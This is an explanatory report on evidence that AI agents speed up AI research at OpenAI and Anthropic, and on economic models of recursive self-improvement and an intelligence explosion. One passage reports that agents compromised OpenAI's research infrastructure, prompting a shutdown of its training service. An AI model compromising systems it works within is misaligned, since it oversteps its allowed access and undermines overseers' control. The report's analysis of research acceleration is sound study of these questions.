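A drop in requests for human technical support at OpenAI may be better evidence that AI agents really help researchers than more obvious signs are. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions moved. People seem to have stopped asking because the agents could answer. Nobody had set up these numbers as a measure of progress, so there was no reason to try to raise or lower them.

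To find out what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme by Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August it had grown further, and technical help and monitoring training runs had also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share.

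An AI classifier also judged whether the agents succeeded. Excluding cases with unclear outcomes, success rates generally rose from January to July for both short and long tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's "intern" can therefore do such tasks, but usually with human help. OpenAI's definition of the intern sets no minimum success rate, so it is hard to say exactly when the agents met it.

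### Success on longer research tasks

OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves, because someone has to check the failures too. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that take three hours each by hand, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves 6.9 hours of work on average and checking takes five, for a net saving of 1.9 hours. At 46%, it saves 13.8 hours and checking still takes five, so the net saving is 8.8 hours. This may partly explain why the use of agents grew so quickly. By the November report, the median researcher used $2,400 of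 AI a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A training run continuously produces measurements that show when something has gone wrong. Inference code has to be correct and very fast, and it usually has to work within a large existing system, so an agent has more ways to fail.

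The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46% success rate as a share of delegated tasks. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do, so the rate can rise even if the agents stay the same.

Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is 30%. If it makes up 40% in October, the rate is 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of work. OpenAI's September figures show growth in monitoring between January and August, so a change in the mix of tasks may account for part of the increase in the success rate.

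The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers may give agents harder tasks once they handle the easy ones reliably. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Anthropic's speed test avoids this problem by giving every model the same code, but it covers only one kind of work. Giving each new model a fixed set of past research tasks would avoid the problem too, and would cover more kinds of work.

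### Who is doing the improving?

At both companies, people and agents together change the training code and infrastructure, which in turn changes the weights of the next model. This is the widest of the loops described at the beginning, and it contains many smaller ones, such as an agent that speeds up a piece of code until it passes its tests.

The smaller loops often have automatic evaluators, including tests, timers and Claude's reviews of its own code. People make the larger decisions. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to train its models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

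This is assisted engineering on a very large scale. If the researchers at either company stopped working, agents could go on running experiments for a while, but METR's findings suggest that they couldn't yet complete the most important parts of training a better model. Anthropic also says it hasn't reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its own successor.

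There is nevertheless good evidence that each generation of models is more useful than the last in making the next one. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4 at speeding up training code, and OpenAI's agents probably improved at research tasks even after allowing for changes in what people delegate. The strict test with a frozen copy would require a laboratory to develop two successors with the same staff and computing power, one using its newest agents and the other using agents from a year earlier. That would be very expensive. METR's comparison of two periods at Anthropic is the nearest substitute, but staff numbers and research methods also changed between them. The loop is probably recursive, with people as an essential part of it.

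It is harder to judge whether the gains will continue. Anthropic's combined benchmark scores show no sign of levelling off, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though the details are among the evidence that Anthropic removed. But Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress difficult to detect.

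People also spend a growing share of their time on the work that agents do badly, as the queue for code review at Anthropic shows. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. An agent can set up an experiment in an afternoon when the setup used to take two days, but the experiment may still have to wait for a free chip, and the training run takes as long as before.

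## Does faster AI research lead to runaway growth in capability?

The argument for an intelligence explosion has become more concrete since I. J. Good made it in 1965. It now has three premises: AI speeds up AI research, faster research produces better AI, and each better AI speeds up research by at least as much as the last one did. If all three hold, progress keeps accelerating even if AI companies hire no one and buy no more chips.

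METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before supports the first two premises. The third is harder to establish, because a real feedback loop can still die out. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, and each later model adds half as much as the one before. The next gains are 5% and 2.5%, and the total speedup never exceeds about 21%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an older example of feedback, in which better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, and that loop has not caused an explosion.

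Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous improvement, as METR (2026) points out in a July note. The note introduces *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that mostly avoids the term. The economists ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

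### When the loop sustains itself

Both papers build on a standard economic model of innovation. With computing power added, it looks like this:

speed of progress = labour^a × computing power^b / software quality^h

Software quality is roughly how much a company gets out of each chip, and the speed of progress is the percentage growth in software quality per year. The exponent *a* determines how much research speeds up when labour increases, and *b* determines how much it speeds up when computing power increases. The exponent *h* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

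Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software quality doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run on those chips, so labour doubles too. The top of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^a and the bottom by 2^h. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if

a > h

If *a* is smaller than *h*, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades.

Chan and colleagues take their figures from earlier estimates for three fields of AI research, in which *a* is 1.2 to 1.9 times *h*. On average, *a* is 1.40 and *h* is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress.

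These estimates credit all past research to labour, although the supply of chips was also growing quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the returns to labour look too high. The last column below shows what happens if computing power deserves half the credit, which cuts *a* to 0.70:

| Doubling of software quality | Time needed if a = 1.40 | Time needed if a = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
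| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 11 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 25 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 9 years |

In the first case, progress ends up more than ten times as fast as today. In the second, progress slows down even though AI has replaced every human researcher. With these figures, the loop sustains itself only if labour accounts for more than 72% of progress.

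Even without this correction, the estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90% intervals include values at which progress would fade. The model also fails if the doublings in the first case continue without limit, because they would all fit into 19 months and software quality would then be infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, since researchers have to solve some problems in order and chips can only run so fast.

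### How strong is the loop now?

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each small improvement in models must raise research productivity for capability growth to become runaway. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, of which Anthropic has its own version, and estimate that each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

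Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff were right in the spring of 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, the gain was about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about four. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, especially since the staff probably overestimated their gains. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the first.

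The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research resources also triple. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly increase in efficiency. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

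### Working backwards from a doubled pace

Cotra estimated that for the pace of progress at Anthropic to have doubled, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. That would take four to nine times as much labour if labour and computing power matter equally.

To try other weights, let *w* be labour's share, with computing power making up the rest:

labour speedup = (software speedup)^(1/w)

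| Share of labour | Share of computing power | Labour speedup if software improves 2× as fast | Labour speedup if software improves 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4× | 9× |
| 40% | 60% | 5.7× | 16× |
| 30% | 70% | 10× | 39× |
| 20% | 80% | 32× | 243× |

The 32-fold speedup in the last row is hard to believe. Cotra explains that a tenfold speedup is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. Few people would say that AI has given Anthropic's researchers 32 days for every one. So if computing power has an 80% share, AI probably didn't cause most of the acceleration that METR measured. If METR is right that it did, labour must matter much more than an 80% share for computing power implies.

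Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome requires the third premise to hold, and a single doubling of the pace can't show that it does.

### Has progress already sped up?

The best-known measure of long-term progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It used to double about every seven months, or grow a little over threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of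 spending on computing power.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Both rates are well above the old trend, but they don't suggest that growth is still accelerating. METR's tasks are also becoming too short to show whether it is. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is close to the longest it can measure.

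A long horizon doesn't mean a model works reliably for that long. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6's horizon shrinks to about one hour if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths score. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

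The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools. Companies haven't focused their training on such conditions, which may explain the result. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then stayed steady. The speed-up came in 2024, alongside a new way of training models, when AI was still doing little AI research. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that progress can speed up suddenly, but weak evidence of a feedback loop. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted well, so the data don't rule out a feedback loop.

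The faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025 is a better candidate. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought the company had probably just caught up with its rivals or used unusually large amounts of computing power to train Mythos Preview. He preferred an estimate that the model made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In METR's later data, Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend, so a single unusual model is a less convincing explanation.

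If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should also come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) covers public records up to August. Reports of security flaws rose sharply; for example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. In mathematics, new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, though METR warns that the count doesn't measure their value. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR concluded that discovery in mathematics had accelerated "somewhat".

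METR found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms, the field closest to AI research. It tracked seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI contributed five improvements to the contest, but they made up a fairly small part of the total gain.

This is surprising, since Mythos Preview made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast. One likely reason is that people had already spent years improving the programs METR followed, so there was less left to gain. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which METR considers plausible. If so, public records miss the improvements that matter most to the feedback loop.

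### Chips and harder ideas

Automated labour could become plentiful very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models.

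Those researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in research. Their two models gave conflicting answers. Cotra's calculation assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips. This assumption matters more than the exact weights in the calculation, because if it is wrong, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

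The answer depends mainly on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and some past improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, the available data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause runaway growth. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI might improve those predictions. Better AI also brings in money for more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build.

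Training a leading model also takes time, often three months or more. A company can keep improving a model after its main training run, though nobody knows by how much.

Diminishing returns could stop the loop even with plenty of chips. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's peak speed, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Progress would speed up until the parts AI helped least limited further gains, much as the rest of Gemini's training limited how much time AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could save.

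Existing estimates of research returns mostly leave out improvements in scaffolds and post-training, so the true returns could be higher. Mowshowitz, summarising METR's work at Anthropic, reports no strong diminishing returns so far. That is some evidence against an early stall, but most of METR's data on this are secret.

### Tasks that nobody can score

AI has sped up most on measures where a program can check the answer. Salvaggio argues that this kind of progress won't give models everything they need to improve themselves. The essay's best evidence is an experiment that gave agents the research questions from papers people had submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own studies, which the human researchers then graded. They handled the engineering but failed badly at the research, and often carried on with an approach after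 it had clearly stopped working.

Even in programming, work can pass a test without being good. METR's *Notes* report that, in a sample from recent agents, maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the tests.

Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only had to choose the direction, each researcher could oversee far more work. This is a good reason to expect faster research, but it doesn't show that the loop could run without those people.

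Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that capabilities could accelerate in a narrow range of tasks. Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a program trains faster. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving algorithms while making slow progress at work that needs judgement. Salvaggio would then be right that the gains are narrow, but each gain might still help produce the next.

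### Slow people and institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

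Their argument is mainly about what happens outside AI companies, so it doesn't rule out very rapid progress inside them. An AI company can adopt a new model for its own research almost at once, while a hospital may take years. Anthropic agrees that much of life can't speed up to match AI progress. For example, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

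Slow institutions could still hold back AI research, because it depends on land, electricity and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. If computing power is the main bottleneck, such cancellations would directly weaken the self-improvement loop.

### Anthropic's three futures

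In June 2026, Anthropic described three ways the trend could continue:

1. **Progress stalls.** Research judgement may not improve with more training, or chips and energy may run short. Today's AI still spreads through the economy, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
2. **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development work, while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
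3. **AI builds its own successors.** People mainly oversee and check the work, and the pace depends on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient algorithms.

Anthropic considers the first future unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off, and thinks we are probably heading for the second. The third meets the model's assumption of full automation, but it would lead to an explosion only if *a* is also larger than *h*. With too few chips, progress could slow each year even if AI designed every new AI model.

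Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different outcomes. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). They gave these estimates in August 2025, before the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic.
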